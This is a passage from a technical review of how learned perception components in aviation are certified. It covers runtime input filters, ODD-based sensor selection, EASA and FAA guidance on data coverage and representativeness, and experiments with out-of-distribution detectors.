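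Cima and colleagues suspect that defining a safe fallback may be the hardest part of the design. They discuss a standard for drones, ASTM F3269-17, in which a trusted monitor watches a complex function and switches to a trusted recovery function when necessary. EASA does not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance. In one of their examples, a neural network guides a taxiing aircraft along the centreline, and the monitor can stop the aircraft. Braking is simple to implement, but an aircraft stopped on an active runway may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

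Drones can have a fallback that needs no perception, such as opening a parachute after a failure. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) compared this fallback with a monitored learning-based system that looks for a safe landing area, and the monitored system appeared much safer. Even a dependable fallback can therefore be a poor choice, and triggering it often is a drawback in a filter.

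Cima and colleagues raise two further objections to relying on a monitor. First, if recognising unsafe conditions takes a system as complex as the one being monitored, engineers may do better to put that complexity into the monitored system. Second, even a perfect monitor only detects failures, so it does not ensure that the component does its job. The second objection applies to every filter. The first applies to a monitor that has to recognise another aircraft on the runway, but hardly to one that compares a bank angle with a limit.

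A system can also respond gradually. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a network of conditional probabilities to calculate a confidence score for the parking system's object detector from current conditions such as light and fog. The score comes with a variance, which measures its uncertainty. A car could slow down as the score falls and stop only when it becomes very low. Engineers would still have to choose the thresholds for slowing and stopping, and the score can reflect only conditions that the car measures.

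### Filtering inside and outside the component

An engineer can put a check in the component's own pre-processing or in the subsystem around it. Kaakai and colleagues use the pre-processing check to mask inputs outside the model's ODD, and the subsystem check for inputs that are also outside the component's ODD.

The location of a check affects what information it can use. A check in pre-processing has direct access to the raw camera signal and the image that the model will receive. A check in the subsystem can compare the component's output with data from other equipment, such as radio guidance. *Can Urban Air Mobility become reality* (2023) describes a check of this wider kind at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), where researchers extended a flight-operation monitor to cover the operational design domain (ODD) of a person detector.

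The filter's location also affects the safety calculation. Pai gives the whole component one assurance level and one permitted failure probability. A filter in the pre-processing is part of that component, so if it wrongly withholds a sign, the miss counts against the permitted 2 in 10,000. The component is also part of a single channel, in which the loss of any element disables the whole channel, so a fault in the filter would stop the alerts even if the model were working perfectly.

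A check outside the component can keep running when the component's processor fails. But Cima and colleagues argue that an external monitor should not justify developing the component less rigorously. They want the network, its tracking software and its out-of-distribution monitor together to have a high assurance level.

### Choosing a source whose ODD is satisfied

A system with several sensors or models for the same task can use declared conditions to choose among them. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, by Torens, Schirmer and Durak, presents a method for this that they developed at DLR. Every source, including conventional sensors, has its own operational design domain (ODD). The system forwards the output of one source whose ODD conditions currently hold, rather than combining outputs as sensor fusion does.

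A small drone may lack the power to run every source all the time, but a source that is switched off cannot supply an output when the drone suddenly needs one. Torens and colleagues therefore select sources one step ahead. They describe the drone by a set of states and the possible transitions between them. The basic method lists every state that can follow the current one and activates every source whose ODD holds in at least one of them. An optimised method activates the smallest set of sources that covers all the next states.

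In the paper's example, a laser altimeter works from 0 to 30 metres and a satellite-based one from 15 to 1,000 metres. The altitude can change by at most 5 metres per step.

| Altitude now | Possible next altitudes | Active under the basic method | Active under the optimised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5, 10, 15 m | Both | Laser |
| 20 m | 15, 20, 25 m | Both | Laser |
| 30 m | 25, 30, 35 m | Both | Satellite |
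| 35 m | 30, 35, 40 m | Both | Satellite |

The laser altimeter is still valid at 30 metres but not at 35, so the optimised method already relies on the satellite-based altimeter at 30 metres. This saves power but means the method stops using the more accurate laser reading slightly early.

Torens and colleagues apply the same method to models that detect people on the ground. One model covers altitudes from 0 to 20 metres, another 20 to 50 metres and a third 40 to 60 metres. Developers can verify each model against its own ODD and add a new model without retraining the rest. The selector is a small deterministic program, and engineers can calculate most of its decisions in advance and store them in a table, so conventional software assurance is enough for it.

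The method works best when neighbouring ODDs overlap. The low and middle models share only the altitude of exactly 20 metres. If a drone at that altitude moves in 5-metre steps, it could be at 15 or 25 metres next, and no single model covers both, so both models have to run. An overlap of 5 metres would remove this need. Speed limits can also leave gaps. The low model allows at most 5 metres per second, so a drone flying at 8 metres per second at an altitude of 15 metres has no valid detector. The selector can report this gap, but designers have to close it with another model or a restriction on the flight.

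The guarantee holds only if the description of possible transitions is complete. If a gust lifted the drone from 20 to 35 metres in one step, the optimised method would have only the laser altimeter running, outside its ODD. The selector also needs an altitude value to choose between altimeters, so an error in that value can make it choose the wrong one. Torens and colleagues assume that sources switch on and off instantly, and they have not yet tested the method in flight.

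### How many rejections are correct

A filter that catches most unsuitable inputs can still be wrong most of the time when it rejects something. Suppose that 1% of inputs are unsuitable, and that the filter catches 95% of those but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 inputs:

- 1,000 are unsuitable. The filter rejects 950 and accepts 50.
- 99,000 are good. The filter rejects 4,950 and accepts 94,050.

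Only 950 of the 5,900 rejections are correct, or about 16%. Of the 94,100 accepted inputs, 50 are unsuitable, or about 0.05%. In general, if r is the share of unsuitable inputs, c the share of them that the filter catches and f the share of good inputs that it rejects, then

share of rejections that are correct = r · c / [r · c + (1 − r) · f]

share of accepted inputs that are unsuitable = r · (1 − c) / [r · (1 − c) + (1 − r) · (1 − f)].

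The same filter gives very different results when the share of unsuitable inputs changes.

| Unsuitable inputs | Rejections that are correct | Accepted inputs that are unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |

A laboratory test with equal numbers of good and unsuitable images corresponds to the last row. An operator who expected 95% of rejections to be correct in service would find the actual share much lower.

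The filter may also prevent fewer errors than its catch rate suggests. Suppose the model is wrong on half of the unsuitable inputs and on 2% of the good ones, and the filter's false alarms are unrelated to the model's errors. Without the filter, the model gives 2,480 wrong outputs per 100,000 inputs. With it, 1,906 remain, nearly all of them on good inputs. The filter prevents 574 wrong outputs but leaves 5,900 inputs without an output. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a wrong output is compared with a missing one.

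Cima and colleagues ask for a careful analysis of the probability that unsuitable data get past the detector, because no performance guarantee covers such data. If 0.05% of accepted inputs were unsuitable and the model failed on all of them, the worst case, they would add 5 failures per 10,000 accepted inputs. That hardly matters if the model is allowed to miss one image in ten, but it exceeds Pai's target of 2 in 10,000 taxi operations if the unsuitable condition lasts for a whole encounter with a sign.

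Unsuitable images tend to come in runs. A filter that catches 95% of them might miss one image in twenty during every foggy approach, or every image in one foggy approach out of twenty. Later processing may smooth over the brief lapses in the first case, but in the second the component is unprotected for the whole approach.

### How pre-processing can disguise an unsuitable input

Pre-processing often forces values into the range that a model expects. If this happens before the filter runs, the filter can miss inputs that were originally out of range. For example, the take-off model's ODD ends at sea level. A program that clips altitudes to the permitted range turns −500 ft into 0 ft, and a later range check accepts the result. The filter has to test the original value, or the clipping step has to report that it changed the value.

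The same problem occurs with images. Cima and colleagues point out that software can brighten a very dark image to a standard level, but the result may contain less information than an image that was bright to begin with. The corrected image has normal brightness but is abnormal in some other property, which perhaps nobody is tracking.

For example, suppose a dark grey-scale image uses only the 16 darkest of 256 levels. Multiplying every pixel value by 17 spreads them over the full range from 0 to 255, and the average brightness may then be normal. But the image still has only 16 levels, so its entropy cannot exceed 4 bits, compared with a maximum of 8 for an ordinary image. A check on entropy might therefore catch the image even though it passes a check on brightness.

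Resizing can remove the object the model is supposed to find. Cima and colleagues show a 12-million-pixel picture in which a helicopter occupies one pixel. If software reduced that picture to 512 by 512 pixels by averaging, each new pixel would combine about 46 old ones, and the helicopter would almost disappear. A filter applied after resizing would receive what looks like an ordinary view of empty sky.

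Pai avoids these problems by assuming that pre-processing adds no undesired information to the images, but a real system needs evidence for that assumption. Checking both the raw signal and the final image helps, because camera faults are easiest to detect in the raw signal and pre-processing faults show up only in the final image.

### Shared blind spots

A filter adds little protection if it fails on the same inputs as the model. Dario and colleagues set the limits of the statistical check using the model's training images. If such a training set included many blurred images with badly placed labels, the model would learn to draw poor rectangles on blurred images, and the check would accept blur as normal.

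A second filter does not necessarily help. Suppose two filters each catch 95% of unsuitable inputs and reject 5% of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 2 or 3 of 1,000 unsuitable inputs get past both. If they miss the same unsuitable inputs, 50 get past, the same as with one filter. They may still reject different good inputs, in which case the system loses almost 10% of good inputs instead of 5%.

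Checks that use different information are less likely to fail together. The taxiing system that Cima and colleagues describe has three checks. The first uses satellite and inertial navigation to detect when the aircraft has strayed too far. The second compares the neural network's output with that of a conventional program for finding the centreline. The third looks for unfamiliar images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, but the system's designers did not trust it enough to let safety depend on it. The conventional program uses different methods from the neural network, but if both use the same camera, mud on the lens could cause errors in both without affecting the navigation check.

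### Flickering near a limit

Sensor readings contain noise, so a measured value close to a limit can repeatedly cross it. If the aircraft banks at 9.9° and the sensor's error is up to half a degree, the rule check may accept one picture and reject the next. The rectangle then appears and disappears, and the function that uses it has to keep restarting.

A common remedy in control engineering is hysteresis, which uses different limits for switching off and on. The check could reject pictures above 10° and start accepting them again only below 9°. The extra margin has to lie inside the declared limit, or the filter would accept inputs outside the ODD. However, the system loses some valid pictures between 9° and 10° after each violation.

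Overlapping ODDs can also prevent repeated switching when a system chooses among sources. Torens and colleagues allow any order of priority where several sources are valid. If the laser altimeter always has priority, a drone hovering around 30 metres will switch back and forth between altimeters. If the selector instead keeps the current source while the drone remains within that source's ODD, the drone changes to the satellite-based altimeter above 30 metres and returns to the laser only below 15 metres. The selector then has to store which source it was using, and engineers have to include that stored state in their tests.

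Cima and colleagues warn that switching may introduce behaviour that is unexpected and hard to analyse. They cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this kind of architecture.

### Testing the model with its filter

A filter changes the distribution of inputs that the model receives, so a failure rate measured without it does not apply to the filtered system. Let a(x) be 1 if the filter accepts input x and 0 if it rejects it. With e(x) and P(x) as in Pai's formula for failure probability, the failure rate among accepted inputs is

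P(failure | accepted) = Σ e(x) · a(x) · P(x) / Σ a(x) · P(x), summed over all x in X.

In the invented example of the airline whose crews switch on the runway detector early, 40% of the images are distant. The model fails on 20% of these and 1% of the others, so its overall failure rate is 8.6%. A filter that stops every distant image reduces the rate among accepted images to 1%. A filter that stops only 90% of them lets through 4 distant images for every 60 near ones, which raises the rate to 2.2%. Engineers who tested with the first filter and installed the second would underestimate the failure rate by more than half.

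Filtering can increase the measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 10 out of 100 images, and the filter rejects 20 images that the model would have handled correctly. The model still fails on 10 of the remaining 80, so the failure rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

The test also has to give the filter the kind of inputs it will get in service. The position and attitude for the synthetic landing images come from the image generator's records, but in service they come from sensors with errors. The rule check will therefore accept some images from just outside the cone and reject some from just inside it. Engineers can simulate this by adding realistic errors to the recorded values before running the check.

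Changing a limit after the tests, perhaps because crews complain about false alarms, changes a(x) and therefore the failure rate. Engineers can recalculate the rate without rerunning the model if they have kept the model's result and the filter's measurements for every test image, including those the filter rejected.

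## Guidance documents and studies of whether the data covers the domain

A failure rate measured in testing depends on the test data, so an authority approving a component needs to know how well those data match the conditions in which the component will operate. EASA sets out what it expects in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024.

### EASA's objectives and their force

The paper sets numbered objectives for "the applicant", the company seeking approval. For many of them, EASA also suggests ways to meet the objective, which it calls "anticipated means of compliance". EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but the agency can apply an objective to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out EASA's expectations for that project. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre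 and Cofer, reports that EASA has already done this with several manufacturers and suppliers.

These objectives concern the operating conditions and the data:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| CO-04 | Define how the whole system will operate, including its operational domain (OD) |
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the component's ODD and trace them to the OD "when applicable" |
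| DA-04 | Set data quality requirements, including completeness, representativeness and independence between data sets |
| DM-01 | Collect data in accordance with the ODD |
| DM-07 | Verify that the data meet the requirements |
| DA-02 | Write requirements for the component that include ODD monitoring and detection of out-of-distribution inputs |
| EXP-05 | Give the system the ability to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD |

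For the runway detector, the bank limit of 10° traces to a parameter of the aircraft's OD. A limit on image blur has no matching parameter in the OD, because blur is a property of the camera image. EASA allows such additional parameters and gives brightness, contrast and blur from vibration as examples. Experts in both the component and the surrounding system should then review whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete.

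Objective DM-06 calls for three separate data sets for training, validation during training, and the final test. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the other two. That is a weak form of independence for camera images, and Dario and colleagues' split by runway is stricter. EASA would also prefer the test set to come from real data, with synthetic data as a complement, but the runway detector's test images are all synthetic.

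The paper also covers moving an approved function to a new airport. EASA expects the company to review the ranges of the ODD parameters and collect data for any changes, but in principle expects no new parameter. A new parameter may be needed, however, if the new airport is the first place where an undeclared condition varies. For example, if every sign in the original data was freshly painted, engineers had no reason to declare fading as a parameter, and checking the old ranges at an airport with faded signs will not reveal the omission.

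### Where EASA separates the ODD from the distribution

Objective DA-02 lists ODD monitoring and detection of out-of-distribution inputs as separate requirements. Objective EXP-05 partly merges them, because it includes monitoring of the ODD boundaries "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". The two objectives could be reconciled if the ODD monitor tracks the distribution of the declared parameters, such as bank angle, and the out-of-distribution detector flags unusual images, but EASA does not specify this division.

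A monitor needs several inputs to detect a shift in distribution. Suppose that the bank angles in the training data are spread evenly from −10° to 10°, and that an airline's approaches all have angles between 8° and 10°. Each angle is within the training range, but only one approach in ten would have such an angle under the training distribution, so the probability of three in a row is one in a thousand. The monitor can raise an alert after a few approaches, but the first approach alone does not justify rejection.

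EASA's Objective EXP-08 includes monitoring results in the data that the operator records. EASA gives an example of how the manufacturer could use these records, which is to look for drift in the input distribution relative to the initial assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD). This checks the fleet over weeks or months but does not protect an individual landing.

EASA's definition of representativeness is harder to apply. It requires verifying that the data were "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". In ordinary statistical usage, uniform sampling gives every region of the same size the same chance, while sampling from the right distribution gives common conditions a higher chance than rare ones. The two coincide only if all conditions are equally common. EASA seems to mean sampling from the right distribution, given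 the words in brackets, but a supplier who takes "uniformly" literally will deliver a very different data set.

### Coverage and representativeness

A data set covers an ODD if every region of the ODD contains enough data. It is representative if the regions appear in the same proportions as in service. EASA's word for the first property is completeness. If engineers divide the ODD into cells, n(c) is the number of images in cell c, N is the total number of images and p(c) is the share of operational inputs in that cell, then

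coverage: n(c) ≥ k for every cell c that can occur

representativeness: n(c) / N ≈ p(c) for every cell c

where k is the smallest number of images that the engineers consider enough. In the invented example of the taxiing aircraft, 5% of encounters with a sign happen at dusk. Three sets of 10,000 images, each from a different encounter, would compare as follows if k is 1,000.

| Daylight images | Dusk images | Covers the ODD | Representative |
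|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 500 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 0 | No | No, but the shares differ by only 5 percentage points |

The last set shows why a small difference in distribution does not prove safety. It contains no dusk images, so a model trained on it has no examples of dusk to learn from, and a test on it would not measure performance at dusk.

Rare conditions make it expensive to achieve both properties with one random sample. If a condition occurs in 1 of 10,000 encounters, a representative set needs about a million encounters to contain 100 examples. Engineers can instead collect equal numbers from each cell and correct the proportions afterwards:

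estimated failure rate = Σ p(c) · (failure rate measured in cell c), summed over all cells.

With the earlier miss rates of 5% by day and 30% at dusk, the evenly divided set gives a raw miss rate of 17.5%. Weighting the two rates by 0.95 and 0.05 gives 6.25%, the correct average for this timetable. If the timetable changes, engineers can reweight the results with the new shares without collecting more images. The correction requires a good estimate of p(c) and some data in every cell, so it can fix unrepresentative proportions but not gaps in coverage. It also assumes that the images within each cell are typical of that cell.

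EASA asks for all three data sets to be complete and representative, but one method it suggests for checking completeness works against representativeness. Principal component analysis reduces each data point to two or three numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible, so that engineers can plot the whole set. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly, and suggests thinning out clusters or adding examples to empty spaces. Thinning out a cluster of daylight images would make the set more even but less like the operation it is meant to represent. An empty space may also correspond to a combination of values that cannot occur.

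For representativeness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests on simple parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. Such tests can miss a real mismatch in a small set. Suppose that a test set of 400 independent images contains 12 from dusk, where 20 would match the operational share of 5%. The chi-square statistic is

(12 − 20)² / 20 + (388 − 380)² / 380 = 3.4,

which is below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the test reports no significant difference. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the statistic is 34 and the difference is unmistakable. A company therefore has to show that its sample was large enough to detect a mismatch that matters. EASA adds a related precaution, which is to set the requirements for a method before choosing it, so that nobody picks the test that the data happen to pass.

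EASA also warns that tests on simple parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. As an alternative, it describes a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that the set is in-distribution. The function must return a high value for sets known to be in-distribution and a low value for sets known not to be. Engineers can test it without labelling any images, but they still have to choose the out-of-distribution sets, and the results give little information about kinds of departure they left out.

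EASA commissioned a research project to find out how well such methods work. For the *MLEAP* final report (2024), the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. They tried the most promising methods first on small data sets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on aviation tasks, including detecting damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

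Most of the methods did not measure completeness or representativeness directly, and none could isolate the influence of even a few of the factors. All required careful interpretation by experts. The methods gave some information about tables and images, but the experiments on numerical representations of speech produced nothing useful. The project recommends combining several methods, using the ODD to guide data collection and the trained model to help identify what the data lack. The findings apply to the methods of 2024, and the project presents its survey as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. They still mean that a company cannot meet Objective DM-07 by running a single tool and reporting its score.

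### The state of the rules and standards

EASA plans to turn the Concept Paper's guidance into formal rules through task RMT.0742, which it says will produce generic rules and acceptable means of compliance suited to each area of aviation. The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

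The consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework in the rules for each area, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. An NPA is a draft for comment and is not binding. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places both the rulemaking and Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in a phase from 2024 to 2027.

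The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, whose work led to the categories of Kaakai and colleagues, is writing the accompanying industry standard, ARP6983 (SAE's name) or ED-324 (EUROCAE's). EUROCAE opened a draft to public comment in August 2025, with a deadline in mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented the same month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development, but it covers 2025 and so does not show whether the committee met its target.

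Aviation engineers assign development assurance levels from A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA likewise will not initially accept learned components at levels A and B. Pai's sign detector would probably be in scope, since a missing alert is a minor failure, which normally leads to level D.

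EASA is concerned that the standard may arrive too late to support the rulemaking, and wants it to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the standard focuses more on the development process than on the finished component. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, and has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness.

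The FAA's definition of data completeness requires development data to cover the domain of valid input values. Representativeness is not defined separately, though the expected error depends on it. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report the definition of behaviour, a model's output counts as intended behaviour if the input is inside the ODD and as unintended behaviour if it is outside. Taken literally, this makes a badly placed rectangle on a clear daylight approach intended behaviour and a perfect one in fog unintended. These terms describe only where the input lies, so an applicant has to use precision and expected error to show whether the output is right.

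For road vehicles, separate ISO documents cover operating conditions and data. ISO 34503 (2023) provides a hierarchy of terms for describing the ODD of an automated driving system. Its top-level categories are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) concerns the safety of AI in road vehicles and includes guidance on data sets. A manufacturer could use the first to declare that a car drives itself only on dry motorways in daylight, and the second to argue that the images for its pedestrian detector suit those conditions.

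### An audit of the runway images

Dario and colleagues compared the 12,212 synthetic training images of runways in LARD with the ODD and found that 4,344 lay outside the approach cone, which left 7,868. They could make this comparison because the image generator had stored the six cone parameters with every image. It would not have been possible with a collection of photographs that lacked such records.

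This audit shows that the remaining images lie inside the cone, but not that they fill it. EASA suggests checking this by dividing the range of each parameter into intervals and counting the data points in each resulting cell. The following calculation applies that method to the numbers from LARD. The last column assumes that the 7,868 images are spread at random over the cone, which favours the data set because clusters would leave more cells empty.

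| Intervals per parameter | Cells | Images per cell, on average | Expected share of empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 10.8 | Practically none |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1.9 | 15% |
| 5 | 15,625 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 99% |

The same images can appear to cover the cone completely or hardly at all, depending on the number of intervals. Three intervals are too coarse for distance, because the nearest one would run from 0.08 to about 1.05 nautical miles, and the runway appears about 13 times as wide at the near end of that interval as at the far end. Ten intervals for every parameter would be wasteful, since two degrees of roll may make little difference to the detector. Engineers need a reason for the width of each interval, preferably evidence that the model's performance changes little within it.

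The cells also do not account for conditions other than the cone parameters. The 7,868 images show 27 runways, so an average cell in the coarsest grid, with about 11 images, is missing at least 16 of the runways. If a concrete runway in dry grassland is harder for the model to detect, the grid could be full and still have no images of such a runway at close range.

Test data need more than one image per cell. If a model makes no errors on 29 independent images from a cell, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate there is below 10%. Doing this for all 729 cells would take 21,141 test images, nearly three times the number of training images inside the cone. Engineers therefore want to remove cells that do not matter, and they need rules for doing so.

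Clipping can distort an audit of data coverage, just as it can cause errors in an input filter. EASA lists capping among the ways to handle outliers. If the ODD limits bank angle to 10° and engineers cap recorded values there, an image taken at 14° will be recorded as 10° but still show a bank of 14°. An auditor will then count more images at the edge of the ODD than were taken there. The audit has to use the original values, which EASA's requirement for traceability to the source data should make possible.

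### From system limits to image requirements

The audit of the cone leaves a gap, because the system's limits are in miles and degrees but the model receives pixels. Cappi and colleagues address this by defining an ODD for the images as well as for the system, and translating constraints on the system into properties of the images. These properties become data quality requirements that can be checked on the data set, again with LARD as the example.

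The distance limits illustrate how such a translation could work for a hypothetical camera with a 60° field of view and images 1,024 pixels wide. A runway 45 metres wide would span about 7 pixels at 3 nautical miles and about 270 pixels at 0.08 nautical miles. A requirement for the data set could then specify runway widths from 7 to 270 pixels, with enough examples at each size. There is also a design problem if pre-processing halves the image size, because the most distant runways would then be less than 4 pixels wide.

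The translation does not work in reverse. A runway 60 metres wide also appears about 7 pixels wide at 4 nautical miles, which is outside the approach cone. An image can therefore meet the requirement on runway width even when the aircraft is outside the system's ODD. Engineers need the image properties to judge the data, but they also need the aircraft's position to judge whether the system is operating within its limits.

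### Coverage when some combinations cannot occur

Two works from 2026 discuss in more detail how to define and cover an ODD. In the first, Stefani and colleagues present a method for excluding impossible or very improbable combinations of parameter values. Such exclusions change the coverage figure even if the data stay the same. For example, a hypothetical ODD with three parameters, each divided into ten intervals, has 1,000 cells. If 600 contain data, coverage is 60%. If engineers show that 300 of the empty cells cannot occur, coverage rises to 600 out of 700, or 86%.

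The increase is legitimate if the 300 combinations are impossible, such as a take-off at Mach 0 from an altitude with no runways. But a company short of data would have an incentive to call a difficult combination improbable. Requiring the authority's consent for statistical exclusions guards against this. The constraints also help find mistakes, because if a recorded flight falls into a supposedly impossible cell, either the constraint or the record is wrong.

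The second work, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and builds on EASA's idea of learning assurance, meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Applied to a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, the framework yields a more finely divided ODD than earlier work did. A finer description lets engineers locate gaps more precisely, but it also increases the number of cells that need data. In the grid for the runway images, going from four intervals to five for each of six parameters almost quadruples that number.

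### Whether an ODD derived from data can check that data

EASA's objectives mostly start with the ODD, since Objective DM-01 has engineers collect data in accordance with an ODD they have already defined. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead uses kernels to construct the ODD from the data. A kernel is a function that measures how close two points are, and its value is typically 1 if they coincide and close to 0 if they are far apart. A boundary based on kernels can follow the shape of the data, including holes and dependencies between parameters that a list of separate parameter ranges would miss.

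Suppose that all recorded take-offs come from airports below 2,000 ft or between 5,000 and 7,000 ft. A range from the lowest to the highest value would include 3,500 ft, although the nearest record is 1,500 ft away. Engineers could instead use a bell-shaped kernel to measure how close a point is to the nearest record, and accept the point if the result is at least 0.1. If the kernel's width is 300 ft, the closeness at 3,500 ft is about 0.000004, so the point is outside the ODD. If the width is 1,500 ft, the closeness is about 0.6 and the point is inside. An engineer has to choose the width based on how quickly the aircraft's behaviour changes with altitude, because the data do not determine it.

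An ODD fitted to a data set is of little use for auditing that data set. If Dario and colleagues had fitted the limits to all 12,212 LARD images and discarded the most extreme 1% as outliers, about 12,090 images would have fallen inside the ODD. The 4,344 images from outside the approach cone would have widened the ODD, and nobody would have noticed that they did not belong to the intended approaches. The fitted boundary would also tend to exclude regions without data, so a coverage audit would reveal few gaps.

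Holding back part of the data for testing does not restore independence. If every recorded take-off was in cool air, a random fifth of the records also contains only cool air and will fit inside a boundary drawn around the rest. The held-back records can show whether the boundary follows individual records too closely, but records from another airline or season are a better test of whether the ODD is complete. The constraint in *Defining Operational Conditions* that ties the ODD to out-of-distribution data adds some outside information, as long as whoever selected those data did not use the same assumptions about what is normal.

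A fitted ODD can still accurately describe the data the model learned from. In the take-off example, an algorithm fitted to the records would have found about the same lower limit for the model as the engineers did, which was sea level. Engineers can find the gap below sea level only by comparing that limit with the component's requirements, which came from the aircraft's intended use. They can therefore derive the model's ODD from data, as long as they do not derive the component's ODD from the same records.

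Fitting an ODD to the data can reveal a dependency that people have overlooked. If the flight recorder logged air temperature, an algorithm that includes every logged quantity would show that the data contain no warm take-offs, although no engineer had declared temperature as a parameter. If the recorder did not log it, the fitted ODD would omit temperature, as would one written by hand.

EASA lets engineers refine the ODD until performance is good enough, so they can respond to poor performance by narrowing the ODD instead of improving the model. If the sign detector misses 30% of images at dusk, its developers can remove dusk from the ODD, and the average miss rate falls from 6.25% to 5% without any change to the model. One encounter in twenty will still happen at dusk, when the aircraft no longer has a usable detector. To guard against this, Objective DA-08 calls for evidence that the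 developers have passed on requirements that arose during learning, including changes to the ODD, to the engineers responsible for the system and its safety assessment. Those engineers then have to decide whether the pilots can do without the alert at dusk or whether the aircraft needs another way to provide it.

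## Controlled experiments with input filters

Researchers with labelled test images can count how many of a model's errors a filter stops and how many correct answers it rejects. They have mostly done this with small photographs and synthetic pictures of runways, so their results show how filters behave but do not give a failure rate for an aircraft in service.

### What a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches

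In 2022, Guérin and colleagues tested whether a system would be safe if its out-of-distribution detector never made a mistake. Because they knew which data set each test image came from, they could simulate such a detector by accepting every image from the familiar set and rejecting every image from an unfamiliar one.

They used three familiar data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets, 27 in total:

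- Three contained new classes from other public data sets.
- Three contained the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation.
- Three contained the familiar test images after an adversarial attack.

They ran two types of network, DenseNet and ResNet, on all 27 sets, which gave 54 scenarios. For each scenario they calculated the detector's recall (the share of the network's errors that it rejects) and precision (the share of its rejections that are network errors).

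In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector accepted more than 7% of the network's errors. All of these errors were on in-distribution images. The detector's precision was always 1, because a network cannot correctly classify an image from a class it was not trained on.

Both figures were lower for altered and attacked images, because the network classified many of them correctly. Guérin and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, but an example can be calculated from their accuracies for brightened CIFAR-10 images. ResNet-34 misclassified 6.3% of the original images and 44.8% of those brightened by a factor of 3. With equal numbers of each, a perfect detector would catch 0.448 / (0.448 + 0.063), or 88%, of the errors, but 55% of the images it rejected would have been classified correctly.

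Recall also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network misclassifies 7% of familiar images and every image from a new class. If half the inputs come from new classes, a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches 93% of the errors. If only 1% do, it catches 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.07), or 13%. In an operation where unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors could be on familiar inputs, which such a detector would not catch.

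### Choosing a detector by the wrong test

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors on the same 54 scenarios. Two used the network's internal features, and the other four used its raw scores or the probabilities derived from them. Outside-the-Box, one of the two that used internal features, encloses the features of the training images in boxes, much as the internal check on the runway detector does.

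The monitors ranked differently at detecting out-of-distribution images than at detecting errors. Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at detecting out-of-distribution images. A developer who looked only at the usual out-of-distribution scores could have passed over the monitor that caught the most errors.

ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and these tended to be outliers that made the boxes much larger. Fitting the boxes only to correctly classified images raised mean recall over the 54 scenarios from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68, although a statistical test detected a slight loss.

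A separate research group, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), has since confirmed the difference between the two tasks on a larger scale. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, they tested 21 detectors on 56 networks. All the networks had the ResNet-50 design and were trained on ImageNet, a large public set of photographs, but by different methods. Most of the unfamiliar images showed classes absent from ImageNet.

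Krumpl and colleagues measured performance by AUROC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen input of the kind it should reject a more suspicious score than one it should accept. Guessing gives 50%. They report these averages for three of the detectors:

| Detector | Unfamiliar images against correctly classified familiar ones | Unfamiliar images against misclassified familiar ones | Misclassified familiar images against correctly classified ones |
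|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, the network's highest class probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN, the distance to the nearest training images | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM, statistics of features from many layers | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

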